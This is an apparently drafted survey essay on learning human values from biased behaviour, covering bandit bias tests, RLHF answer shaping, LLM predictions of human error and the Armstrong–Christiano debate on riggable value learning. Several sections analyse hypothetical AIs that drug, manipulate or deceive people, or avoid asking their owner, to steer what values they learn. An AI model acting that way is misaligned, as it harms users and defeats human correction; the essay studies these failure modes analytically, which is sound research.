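Even if an AI needs some assumptions, researchers can try to find out how few are enough. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn a person's planner from data without telling the AI which biases to look for.

To explain why this would be valuable, they use the example of a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An AI that looks only for impatience might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and then delete the unfinished paper so that the student can have the pleasure of writing it again.

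Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough, because a person who always does the worst thing for the opposite reward would also plan consistently. They therefore add one of two further assumptions, each with its own method:

- The AI knows what the person wants in some tasks. It learns the planner from those tasks, then uses it to infer the rewards in the others.
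- The person is close to rational. The AI starts with a rational planner, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

The tests used simulated people in small grid worlds, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some were rational. Others discounted the future hyperbolically, saw only nearby rewards, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each type also had a noisy version, making twelve types in all. The planner was a neural network that learned from 8,000 demonstrations. Shah and colleagues scored each method by the share of the greatest possible reward that an ideal planner would earn using the inferred rewards.

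On average, the method with known rewards earned 89.5% and the method that started from rationality earned 86.4%. The same kind of network earned 79.7% when it assumed noisy rationality and 67.0% when it assumed perfect rationality, so learning the errors worked better than assuming the wrong ones. When the network learned the planner and the rewards together without starting from rationality, it earned only 2.6%.

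The results for rational people show why an AI cannot use predictive accuracy to find the right explanation. The exact planner in the table replaces the neural network with a standard planning calculation that assumes the person is close to rational.

| Method | Share of possible reward earned | Share of moves predicted correctly in new grids |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
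| Both learned, starting from rationality | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Both learned from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method that best predicted people's actions learned almost nothing about what they wanted, although their wishes were recovered almost perfectly by the worst predictor. The accuracy figures are rough because several moves were often equally good, but the result still strongly supports Christiano's warning that better predictions do not separate errors from values.

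Shah and colleagues concluded that the harm from the neural network's imprecision outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Their figures support this for people who had a systematic bias but no noise. For all five such types, the exact planner did better than both learned planners, even though it ignored the bias. This was partly because an AI could do well on the task just by finding out where the best square was. The exact planner often did badly with noisy people. For those who didn't foresee their own temptation, it earned 47.7%, while the planner learned from known rewards earned 98.5%.

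The experiments give some hope that mild assumptions can help considerably, but none of them involved an AI that influenced the people it learned from. Such influence would make the assumptions less reliable. A man whom an AI has just injected with a drug may plan differently than before, and if the AI assumes that he is still close to rational, it will mistake his craving for a strong preference. Knowing what he wants in other tasks would help only if the AI allowed that the drug may have changed how he plans.

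### What economists assume

Econometricians have faced a related problem for decades in trying to infer preferences and beliefs from people's choices over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews this work and its counterpart in machine learning. Even if people are perfectly rational, observers want to infer more than their observations can determine.

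A theory of someone's behaviour can have more unknowns than the behaviour can determine. Suppose that each day a smoker is either craving or not, and either buys cigarettes or doesn't. From his behaviour, an economist can learn two numbers, the probability that he buys in each condition. To explain them, the economist needs nine: the smoker's reward for each action in each condition (four), his beliefs about how each action in each condition would affect tomorrow's craving (four), and how much he cares about the future (one).

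Economists reduce the number of unknowns by making assumptions. They often treat the discount factor as known. They assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which economists can estimate from data. They also fix the reward of one action in every condition, for instance by setting the reward for not buying to zero. This leaves two unknown numbers, which the two purchase probabilities determine.

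Rawat and Rust warn that fixing this reward is far from harmless, because a model with the wrong value can still fit behaviour perfectly. For simplicity, suppose the smoker considers only today. When he is craving, buying is really worth 0 to him, and going without is worth −2 because withdrawal hurts. An economist who sets going without to 0 will infer that buying is worth 2. The economist will then mistake relief from pain for pleasure, and can't detect the error from the smoker's choices because buying is worth 2 more than going without in both cases.

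The assumption about beliefs can also make an error look like a value. If the smoker underestimates the risk of cancer but the economist assumes he knows the true risk, the economist will infer from the smoker's purchases that he likes smoking more than he does.

Rawat and Rust describe ways to weaken these assumptions. Observing people in two sufficiently different environments can identify their rewards up to a constant, but we must still assume that they are rational. Some predictions about new policies are also the same under every reward function that fits the data. An AI that allowed for every possible planner could not rely on such agreement, because the opposite of any reward function that fits the data would fit too.

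Models that assume rationality can work well in practice. Rawat and Rust report that models estimated on the control group in field experiments have accurately predicted the treatment group's behaviour. Google Maps learned route preferences from 110 million trips, and its recommendations improved by 16–24% on a measure of route quality. These results are good reasons to use such models for prediction and for tasks in which people mostly know what they are doing. They are weaker evidence that people value what they choose, since a model that incorrectly treats relief as pleasure can also predict well.

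Rawat and Rust say that there is still relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people whose rationality is limited. In one success they mention, researchers assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game when they serve, and used where the players chose to serve to infer their beliefs about the chance of winning. The researchers concluded that the servers played suboptimally because these beliefs were distorted. As in the experiments with known rewards by Shah and colleagues, they could identify the errors because they already knew what the players wanted.

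## What further evidence can separate bias from preference

An AI may not already know what people want, as the tennis researchers did. It might experiment on its users, compare what they do with what they approve of, change how it asks them questions, or draw on what people have written about human error. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem still applies, so each kind of evidence helps only when combined with an assumption about people. Some of these assumptions are much easier to believe than others.

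### Users who misread their own results

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI that watches someone choose repeatedly between options with uncertain results. It models the choice as a multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines ("arms") that each pay out at some unknown rate. In each round, the user pulls one arm, wins or loses, and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. To choose the next arm, they draw a random guess of each arm's payout rate from their current beliefs and pull the arm with the highest guess. Under this method, called Thompson sampling, an unbiased user tries uncertain arms now and then but pulls the best one more and more often. The AI sees which arms the user pulls, but not whether they win.

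Everyone in this model wants to win and reasons correctly from what they perceive, but biased users misperceive some results. Biechy and colleagues study two such biases:

- A user with a static bias perceives a win as a win with probability u and a loss as a win with probability v, whatever they expected.
- A user with confirmation bias perceives every win correctly but perceives some losses as wins, and does so more often the more they trust the arm.

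If an arm really pays out with probability μ, a user with a static bias perceives a win with probability

ν = u × μ + v × (1 − μ)

In one simulation with four arms, u is 0.75 and v is 0.15. The third arm pays out 60% of the time, so the user perceives a win with probability 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.51.

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 | Arm 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real payout rate | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
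| Rate the biased user perceives | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.36 |

An unbiased user whose arms really produce wins at the rates in the second row would see wins and losses with exactly the same probabilities as the biased user. If both users start with the same beliefs, they will pull each arm with the same probability in every round. Biechy and colleagues prove that this holds for any static bias and any number of rounds. If the AI starts out considering the two users equally likely, watching the choices will never change that. In simulations, even the best possible rule for guessing which user made the choices, from the choices alone, was right only half the time.

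This bias does little harm because the third arm still looks best. But another simulation uses u = 0.30 and v = 0.80, so the user misses most wins and perceives most losses as wins. To this user, an arm that pays out 20% of the time seems to pay out 70% of the time, and one that pays out 60% of the time seems to pay out 50%. The user comes to prefer the 20% arm, and an AI that assumes the user is unbiased will help them find more arms like it.

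The AI could detect this if it knew the real payout rates. Biechy and colleagues withhold the results from it because they say an AI in real use can't observe them, but an assistant can observe some results. It can often check whether a restaurant was open or a medicine brought down a fever, though not how much someone enjoyed the meal. Errors about facts should therefore be easier to find than errors about enjoyment.

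### Making a trusted option fail

Confirmation bias can do lasting harm, because a user who perceives losses as wins may never leave an inferior arm. Biechy and colleagues prove that this happens with nonzero probability for some starting beliefs. In a simulation with four arms, they compared users' winnings with those expected from the best arm. After 1,000 rounds, the shortfall was 17 times as large for biased users as for unbiased ones.

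One proposed test for confirmation bias is for the AI to make the user pull a trusted arm several times and make the arm fail every time. An unbiased user loses faith in the arm, while a user with a strong confirmation bias perceives the failures as wins and trusts it even more.

Suppose the user starts with a belief equivalent to having seen five wins and one loss, so they expect the arm to pay out 83% of the time. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user's belief is equivalent to five wins and 17 losses, and they expect a payout 23% of the time. They will probably switch, because they expect the two other arms to pay out 33% and 38% of the time. A user who perceived every failure as a win now believes the arm has had 21 wins and one loss, expects a payout 95% of the time, and will almost certainly stay. In simulations with these starting beliefs, 16 forced failures were enough to classify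 users correctly 95% of the time, although the theorem guarantees this accuracy only after 260 failures.

The biased users in these simulations were extremely biased. By Biechy and colleagues' formula, a user with those starting beliefs perceives the first forced failure as a win with probability 0.9997. The test also worked with somewhat weaker biases, and needed 24 forced failures when this probability was 0.89. As the bias weakens further, biased users behave more like unbiased ones. Real people's confirmation bias is probably much weaker than any of these biases, so the low numbers of failures are weak evidence of how long the test would take with them.

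The test can also fail completely. If a user has a static bias and misses some wins but never perceives a loss as a win (v = 0), forced failures look like failures to them, as they would to an unbiased user, so no number of forced failures can distinguish the two. If v is above zero, forced failures provide some evidence, but Biechy and colleagues don't work out how much. They also leave open whether an AI could detect confirmation bias just by watching, so their proof that watching fails and their proof that forced failures work concern different biases.

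A more basic problem is that a person may keep choosing an option because they like it. A diner who returns to a restaurant after five bad meals may remember the food as better than it was, or may be loyal to the owner. Every user in the model cares only about winning, so the test would classify the loyal diner as biased. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that habits or changing goals could also explain people's choices, and that their guarantees hold only for the kinds of user they assume.

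### The test is also an influence

Forcing failures misleads unbiased users. An unbiased user abandons a good arm because the AI has sabotaged it, so their choice is not evidence of how good the arm really is for them. Under the working definition used here, the test manipulates these users in order to find biased ones.

Biechy and colleagues also describe a softer protocol, in which users choose freely and the trusted arm fails only when they pull it. Unbiased users soon stop pulling the arm, which ends their forced failures, while biased users keep returning to it. This protocol took 27 rounds instead of 16 to reach the same accuracy, but it reduced the average number of forced failures for an unbiased user from 16.1 to 9.6. It was also less reliable, and had not reached this accuracy after 600 rounds in the simulation where users perceived the first failure as a win with probability 0.89.

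The softer protocol still deceives people. Biechy and colleagues say that real systems should never fabricate outcomes, and that even 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive. They recommend low-stakes tests that people have agreed to, using counter-evidence they can verify. An assistant could show the diner recent reviews of the restaurant instead of arranging a bad meal. The test would then depend on finding real evidence against the user's belief, and somebody would have to judge how much that evidence should change a reasonable person's mind.

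Biechy and colleagues also gave the AI's role to a small language model, Qwen3-4B. When it saw only users' choices, it was right 49% to 51% of the time. When it also saw a log of the forced failures, its yes-or-no answers were right up to 68% of the time, or 55% under the softer protocol. Its confidence scores were more informative. At best, it gave a biased user a higher score than an unbiased one 92% of the time, so it had picked up most of the evidence but set a poor threshold for separating the two groups.

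When Qwen3-4B played the user instead, it showed some confirmation bias. It reported every success correctly, but the better an option's past record, the more often it reported a failure as a success, up to 35% of the time.

### What people do and what they approve of

An AI can also ask people about their own behaviour, which doesn't require deceiving them. A smoker who buys a packet every morning may object when his assistant suggests adding cigarettes to the weekly shopping. If his purchases and his objection reflect the same values, the conflict between them must come from a bias that affects one more than the other. An AI could therefore look for biases by comparing what people do with what they approve of.

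Suppose, with invented numbers, that his purchases suggest a cigarette is worth 2 to him, while his objections suggest it is worth −1. Several explanations are consistent with both estimates.

| What a cigarette is worth to him | Bias in what he buys | Bias in what he approves of |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | +3, from craving | None |
| 2 | None | −3, from wanting to seem healthy |
| 0 | +2, from craving | −1, from wanting to seem healthy |

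The comparison shows only that the two biases differ by 3. To learn what cigarettes are worth to him, the AI needs an assumption about which source is less biased, or by how much.

Approval often seems a better guide to preferences than actions are. People discount the future less steeply in their stated preferences than in their actions, and someone whose hiring decisions show racial bias may sincerely disapprove of it. But people also approve of things to impress others, and Joe's regret about the cake depended on whether he was hungry when he thought about it. Comparing approval with actions will also miss some biases. If the smoker underestimates the risk of cancer, he may both buy cigarettes and approve of buying them.

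The comparison could help an AI notice its own influence even if it can't tell which source to trust. Suppose it gives a man free cigarettes for a month, and afterwards he buys more of them but approves of smoking no more than before. The mismatch suggests that the gifts may have changed his behaviour without changing his values, and an AI that saw only his purchases would miss it. But this works only if the influence affects one source more than the other. An assistant that flatters a woman for a month might change both which answers she chooses and which she says are good, and the two would still match.

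### Changing how people answer

Another approach is to change people's answers so that they fit the AI's theory better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tested this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a program learns rewards from pairwise comparisons. Participants compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. Each move subtracted one point, each coin added one, and reaching the goal added 50. Participants were taught these rewards first, so the researchers knew which values the answers should reflect.

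People who agree on these values may still compare the clips differently. Suppose the goal is ten moves away. In the first clip, the vehicle makes three moves towards the goal and scores −3. In the second, it makes three moves away from the goal but collects a coin, and scores −2. Someone who adds up the points in each clip will prefer the second, but someone who judges the vehicle's decisions will prefer the first, because driving away from the goal lowers its best possible final score from 40 to 35. A program that assumes people use one method when they use the other may learn the wrong rewards.

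Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people towards each method, and compared their answers with those of a control group.

| What the researchers changed | People in each group | More answers based on adding up points? | More answers based on judging decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the relevant score for each clip | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people to use the method | 10 | Yes | Yes |
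| Trained people in one game, then asked about another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No significant change |

Showing the scores was only a demonstration, because it requires already knowing the rewards that the program is trying to learn. The reworded questions replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?". In a version of the game with random teleportation, neither had a significant effect in the intended direction, and one moved people significantly towards a method it was not meant to encourage.

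The programs usually learned better rewards from the changed answers. But after people had learned to add up points, a program that assumed they used this method did worse with their answers than with the control group's.

The researchers deliberately changed what people said, which could count as manipulation. They argue that they changed only how people express their values, not the values themselves. This is plausible in the game, because people with different values would still answer differently. If each coin took away a point instead of adding one, someone who adds up points would reject the clip with the coin. By contrast, the man in the corrected heroin model craves heroin after an injection whatever his values are.

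But the answers are better evidence only if the program interprets them according to the method people used. If it asked about immediate outcomes but treated the answers as judgements of the vehicle's decisions, it could infer that people care more about coins than about reaching the goal. The experiment also can't show that such training leaves people's own values unchanged, because the researchers supplied the values. Someone who spends months rating a chatbot's answers by a rule might come to like answers that follow the rule. Researchers could check for this by teaching different groups opposite rewards, giving them all the same training, and seeing whether each group's answers still reveal what that group was taught.

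### Written knowledge about human error

Designers could instead supply the missing assumptions by labelling examples. They might tell an AI that a random number influencing a price is a bias, that people are at least weakly rational, and that people often overlook options they have never seen before, and let it infer the rest. This would work well if biases resembled one another more than they resembled preferences. But anchoring, hindsight bias and racial bias have little in common, and some biases may be more like preferences than like other biases, in which case a few labels would not be enough.

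Psychologists and novelists have described far more human errors than any designer could label, and language models have learned from much of this writing. An AI could take its normative assumptions from this knowledge, much as Armstrong suggested doing with his collection of psychology research.

However, a model trained on text about human error may not apply that knowledge when it predicts what people will do. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict which of two gambles people had chosen, across 9,831 problems. People's actual choices correlated at 0.48 with a simple rule that always picks the gamble with the higher average payout. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with that rule, and only 0.61 with what people chose. Its predictions for monkeys were closer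 to people's choices than its predictions for people were.

Choosing whichever option has the higher average payout is a narrow idea of rationality, since someone who takes a certain $5 over an even chance of $11 may just dislike risk. But GPT-4o's predictions were inaccurate whether or not we call people's choices errors.

Liu and colleagues also tested how models infer preferences. Someone who takes one sweet instead of two others probably likes it a lot, but taking the only sweet available is weak evidence of liking it. The models judged how strongly each of 47 such choices suggested a liking for a particular sweet. Psychologists had already found that people make these judgements as if others were almost perfectly rational, and GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's.

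So GPT-4o seems to have learned how people interpret one another, which is close to a no-bias theory. This weakens the suggestion that AI can safely rely on the assumptions people already share, because people seem to assume that others are more rational than they really are. Agreement with human judges, the standard Evans and colleagues used for their donut model, is also less reassuring as a result. Liu and colleagues propose training some models to behave as people expect and others to simulate what people really do. An AI that infers values would need to know what people really do, and would also need a way to tell which parts of that behaviour are mistakes.

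### Newer tests of language models

Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, but *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier ones made on classic tests of cognitive bias. This is weak evidence about how they interpret people, since a model may avoid an error and still recognise it in others, as a good psychologist can.

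A model can also reproduce the effect of a human bias without sharing its cause. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between cheaper and better versions of products in different contexts, such as buying a treat or making an ordinary purchase. Every model chose the better version more often in contexts that suggested pleasure, as people do. According to a theory of human choice, this happens because such contexts make people care less about price and more about quality. Sun and colleagues found both of these changes in only 26% of the combinations of model and context they analysed. They compared the models with the theory, not with people choosing between the same products, so some of the mismatch could come from errors in the theory.

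*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) suggests that models imitate biased behaviour even when the text they learn from calls it a bias. If so, training a model on research about biases could make it more biased, and adding more psychology to its training data would not ensure that it treats a labelled error as an error.

In the most relevant test, models had to predict biased choices. For *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), a chatbot put classic decision problems to 1,648 people. Some problems tested framing, in which the description of the options affects the choice, and others tested whether people favour an option because it is the status quo. The chatbot posed each of the six problems after either a simple or a demanding conversation, which made 12 cases. People showed a significant bias in six of the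 12 cases.

GPT-4.1 correctly predicted whether people would show a bias in nine of the 12 cases, and the newer GPT-5 did so in only four. All three of GPT-4.1's mistakes were predictions of a bias that people didn't show, and it often greatly exaggerated the biases they did show. In a problem about whether to change jobs, people's status quo bias after a simple conversation was about as large as a shift from 39% to 61% choosing an option. GPT-4.1 predicted an effect as large as a shift from 1% to 99%. When Pilli and Nallur told it to act like a human who is highly susceptible to biases, it predicted bias in 11 of the 12 cases and was right in only seven.

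So models can overestimate people's biases as well as their rationality. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) found that GPT-4o and o1-mini made a different mistake, predicting that people would avoid risk more than they did. A designer therefore can't correct a model's predictions about people just by having it assume that they make more errors.

Pilli and Nallur's experiment is also relevant to manipulation, because the chatbot's behaviour changed how biased people were. After the demanding conversation, in which people had to compare and remember details about several musicians, framing had a much larger effect in two of the three framing problems. In one of them, an effect comparable to a shift from 45% to 55% grew to one comparable to a shift from 32% to 68%. An AI would need to predict such changes to know when its own conversation has made people's answers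 less reliable.

GPT-4.1 correctly predicted that this effect would grow but predicted that the other would shrink. Across all six problems, GPT-5 tended to get the direction wrong when predicting how the conversation would change people's biases. Six problems are too few to say much about either model.

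## Whether treating values as fixed prevents manipulation

An AI that could predict how a conversation changes people's answers could also choose the conversation that produces answers convenient for it. A common way to remove this incentive is to have the AI treat each person's values as a fact it can discover but not change, so that it should gain nothing by pushing people towards a particular answer. Armstrong argued in 2016 that an AI built on CIRL would still have an incentive to make people confirm whichever values were easiest to satisfy. Christiano and Taylor disagreed with him in the comments.

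### A robot that avoids its owner

Christiano accepted that a badly designed learner might interfere with its own learning. In an article on the website Arbital, he describes a robot delivering an item to its owner's home or office. The robot is 60% confident that she wants it at home. Delivering to the right place is worth 1 and to the wrong place 0. One route to her home passes the restaurant where she is having lunch, and if she sees the robot going to the wrong place, she will say so.

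Suppose the robot acts on whichever reward function currently seems most likely, which gives 1 for home and 0 for the office. Getting home unseen then scores 1. Passing the restaurant scores only 0.6, because there is a 40% chance that she will send the robot to the office, so it takes a detour to avoid her. If the robot instead treats the right destination as a fact it doesn't yet know, going home unseen scores 0.6 and passing the restaurant scores 1, so it has a reason to let her see it.

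Armstrong replied that the result depends on how the designers define the fact. Suppose the trip to the office uses more energy than the trip home, and the designers define the right destination as the one she names when the robot asks. The robot will then force her to say "home" if it can. Christiano thought this was an unnatural way to build a robot, because it makes her words determine the right destination. In the usual model, her words are only evidence of a preference she already had, and forcing her to say "home" doesn't change that preference.

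### Conservation of expected evidence

Christiano's argument rests on a law of probability. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* states it as a rule that the expected value of a belief after seeing the evidence must equal its value before. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up,

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

The essay's example of breaking the law comes from witch trials. If an accused woman fled, her accusers took this as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had detained her. If both outcomes would make them more confident, they should have been more confident before they saw what she did.

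Taylor's example of the man who may like heroin obeys the law. The AI starts out 40% confident that he likes it and expects him to answer truthfully with probability 0.8. It therefore expects a "yes" with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. A "yes" would raise its confidence to 73% and a "no" would lower it to 14%. On average, its confidence afterwards will be

0.44 × 0.727 + 0.56 × 0.143 = 0.40

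which is where it started. Asking will probably change the AI's mind, but the AI can't expect the change to go in a particular direction.

Christiano called a learning process unbiased if the law holds whatever the AI does. He argued that the law holds for an AI that learns values by Bayes' rule, as long as the AI's actions can't cause the values. He tested this on an AI that wrongly believes people are perfectly reliable, and so believes anyone who says they like death. Suppose the AI could easily make someone say this. If it doesn't realise that its action would produce the words, it will believe them, but it has no reason to take the action. If it does realise, it will no longer treat the words as evidence. Christiano wrote that he could not construct any Bayesian agent that would manipulate people this way.

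### One model or two

Taylor tried to reconstruct what Armstrong had in mind and arrived at an AI with two models, one that predicts what the man will say and one that interprets it. With her numbers, the man still answers truthfully 80% of the time under the interpreting model, but suppose that under the predictive model he is certain to say "yes" after a dose. If the AI gives him heroin, it is sure to end up 73% confident that he likes it, so it scores the dose at about 2.3. Leaving him alone scores 0, so the AI gives him the drug. Its expected confidence has risen from 40% to 73% before it has learned anything, which violates the law of conservation of expected evidence.

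Taylor said that this design was inconsistent with the research on CIRL. Armstrong answered that it wasn't his model. His AI assumes that the man always chooses rationally and explains the "yes" as a conditional preference for heroin, so its predictions and its interpretation agree. They seem to conflict only to people like us, who judge the man's preferences by a different theory.

They therefore disagreed about whether the predictive model and the theory of expression can conflict. Christiano and Taylor assumed that a sensible AI would use one model for both purposes, and that manipulation required two conflicting models. Armstrong thought the two were different kinds of thing. A predictive model implies nothing about values without a theory of expression, and a no-bias theory can fit any prediction by adding conditions to the values.

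Requiring the two to agree still leaves three possible designs.

| Design | What the AI expects after a dose | How it explains a "yes" | Does it give heroin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models that disagree | He will say "yes" | He probably likes heroin | Yes |
| One model, poor predictions (Taylor's example) | He will probably say "no" | He probably likes heroin | No |
| One model, good predictions, no bias | He will say "yes" | He likes heroin if the AI forces it on him | Yes, with Armstrong's scoring |
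| One model, good predictions, named error | He will say "yes" | Heroin makes anyone say "yes" | No, with Armstrong's prior |

Christiano was right that an AI with a single model has no reason to steer its own learning, and only the top row describes an AI that does have one. But the third row ends with the same injection, as in the *Heroin model*, even though the AI treats the man's values as fixed. The injection does depend on how the AI compares the two branches, which was Taylor's other objection.

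The law can't rule out the third row, because it applies only to what the AI expects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI with a no-bias theory thinks one person in 100 has the conditional preference. It expects to attribute that preference to one in 100 of the people it studies, so it obeys the law. But if nearly everyone craves heroin after an injection, it will attribute the preference to nearly everyone it studies. Its beliefs will have moved in a consistent direction because its theory was wrong, without anyone trying to move them.

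Christiano doubted that anyone could construct a good model, and he thought an AI with a bad one was doomed to perform badly. He objected that Armstrong's proposed fixes for manipulation needed a good model too. This is a fair criticism of the fixes, but it also concedes that the protection from treating values as fixed is only as good as the model of how people express them.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

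Four years later, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, defined precisely what it means for an AI to steer its learning. They consider an AI that learns its reward function while trying to maximise it. Everything the AI does and observes makes up a history, h. A learning process is any rule that gives each reward function R a probability after each complete history. This definition is broad enough to include an AI that writes down its own reward function and then reads it.

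A learning process is unriggable if the AI's choice of policy cannot change the reward function that it expects to learn. In symbols, the sum

Σ P(h | π) × e(h)

must be the same for every policy π that the AI could follow, at every point in the history. Here e(h) is the average of the possible reward functions after history h, weighted by their probabilities. This is conservation of expected evidence applied to rewards. If the sum depends on the policy, the process is riggable.

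A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world, and the AI's history matters only as evidence of those facts:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | w) × P(w | h)

where the sum runs over every world w that the AI considers possible. This is the formal version of Christiano's assumption.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Being a banker is easier, so the banker's reward function gives 10 and the doctor's gives 1.

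| What the child believes about the parents | Kind of learning | Why |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, with even odds on either career | Uninfluenceable | Asking either one reveals the same fact |
| Each is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable | The odds are even with either parent, but if they disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the career |
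| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | The child picks a career by picking a parent |

In the riggable case, the child can choose an action that is worse than the alternative under every reward function. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1, whichever career turns out to be right. Under the banker's reward function, asking her gives 9 and asking the father gives 10. Under the doctor's, asking her gives 0 and asking him gives 1. Asking the father is better under both, but the child compares the 9 that comes with the mother's answer to the 1 that comes with the father's, and so asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads to such a sacrifice, while every riggable process leads to one after a suitable relabelling of its reward functions.

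A riggable learner may also avoid asking people what they want. In a small simulated grid, a robot could collect money (worth 10 to a banker) or a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor), and each move reduced the reward by 0.1. The robot could ask either parent which career to pursue, and both were certain to say "doctor", but its learning process treated the two careers as equally likely until it asked. Going straight for the money therefore had an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, while asking would have limited the robot to a reward below 1. The robot learned to take the money without asking, which was worth −0.1 by the doctor's reward function. For the same reason, an assistant could avoid asking a smoker whether he wants to quit.

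### How the two properties are related

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an AI can't expect its own actions to change a fact. But some unriggable processes can be influenced. When the child's parents might disagree, for example, no fact about the world matches what the child learns. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child would conclude that banking is certainly right after asking her and that medicine is certainly right after asking him, but both can't be true in the same world.

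An unriggable process can still allow bad behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues describe an AI that is about to play chess. A coin decides whether it plays white or black, and it is rewarded if its side wins. Before the coin lands, the AI can swap the rewards without swapping the sides, so that it would be rewarded for losing. The chance that it is rewarded for a white win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But the AI will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong had already noted in his exchange with Christiano that conservation of expected evidence was not enough, since an AI that forces people to answer at random also satisfies it.

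Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible worlds is large enough, then for every unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process gives the same expected reward function after every history. However, the facts that the uninfluenceable process learns may be peculiar. In the example with independent parents, if both would say "banker", the correct reward function is one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's. An AI can therefore count as learning a fact about the world even when that fact has little to do with what anyone values.

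*Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's plainer account of the same work, makes a similar point with an example involving two guards, one of whom always lies. An AI is trying to find out whether people prefer cake or death. If it immediately asks a guard at random and acts on the answer, it is learning properly, because it has discovered a fact about what that guard says. But half the time it asks the liar, and then it gives people death when they prefer cake.

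### Asking what would have happened

Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose we tell an AI to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope in an hour's time. It can write its own function and put that in the envelope. If we instead tell it to maximise the function that would have been there had we never switched the AI on, writing its own achieves nothing. In the grid, a robot that had to follow what the mother would say if asked went straight to the money when it knew her answer, and scored 9.9. The riggable robot had to walk over and ask her first, so it scored 9.5.

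This is close to the corrected heroin model, in which the AI judges the man's preferences by how he would behave if it left him alone. But the construction works with any default policy, including one in which the AI injects him first. The preferences it learns would then come from what he would say after an injection, and the learning process would still be uninfluenceable. Choosing a default in which his answers reflect his values requires the same judgement as choosing a theory of expression.

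Treating values as fixed is also difficult in practice. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers of an uninfluenceable process have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking somebody a question.

### A first move that selects the values

CIRL appears to satisfy Christiano's assumption by design, because the human knows the reward from the start and the robot has to infer it. *When the AI closes a door, it opens a window* (Armstrong, 2017) gives an example of what could still go wrong. A woman is in a room with the window closed. She values having it closed at 2 and having it open at 1. The AI can suggest leaving it closed or opening it. It can also suggest a video about mountain climbing, which will make her long for fresh air and raise the value of an open window to 4. Or it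 can suggest that she look up the local pollution, which will frighten her and raise the value of a closed window to 3.

The AI expects the most reward from showing her the video. She watches it, opens the window and is pleased. Armstrong points out that under a no-bias theory the AI hasn't manipulated her, because an open window after the video and an open window without it are just different outcomes with different values. People can see that the window is what matters and that the video changed her mind about it, but the AI would need a theory of expression to recognise this. An over-biased theory wouldn't help, since an AI using it could conclude that she had preferred an open window all along.

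Armstrong also built a more formal version. The robot moves first, and one of its possible moves is manipulative. If it makes that move, the human follows the best policy for some other reward parameter, θ′. Otherwise she follows the best policy for her real one, θ. Her overall policy is

π = I × π(θ′) + (1 − I) × π(θ)

where I is 1 if the robot manipulated her and 0 if it didn't. The robot can predict this policy without knowing either parameter.

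The robot could interpret the human's policy as partly irrational, but Mindermann and Armstrong proved that every policy can be divided into a planner and a reward in more than one way. Alternatively, the robot could look for a single reward that makes her rational throughout. Ordinary CIRL rewards depend only on the current situation and actions, so there may be no such reward among them. If designers let rewards depend on the whole history, there is a parameter θ″ that means "θ′ if the robot made that move, θ otherwise". The robot can then conclude that she has known θ″ all along and is signalling it rationally.

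Formally, this robot is only updating its beliefs about a fixed parameter, but in practice its first move decides whether it will serve the woman who wants θ or the woman who wants θ′. It will choose whichever scores higher. Armstrong considered rescaling the two branches so that neither had an advantage. That is difficult because a robot has no obvious way to tell which rewards are compound. If it treats two compound rewards as basic, the simple rewards become mixtures of them.

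The human could use her first move to tell the robot which of the two parameters she prefers, and this might help. But she would have to know that the manipulation was possible and have a way to express her preference before it happened.

### Shah's defence of CIRL

Armstrong's *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* (2020) argues that the rule linking behaviour to preferences contains almost the whole problem. Armstrong wrote that if the rule is that people know their reward function and are noisily rational, drugging someone with heroin becomes a valid option, and even the best one. Rohin Shah replied that this would follow only for a particular kind of system.

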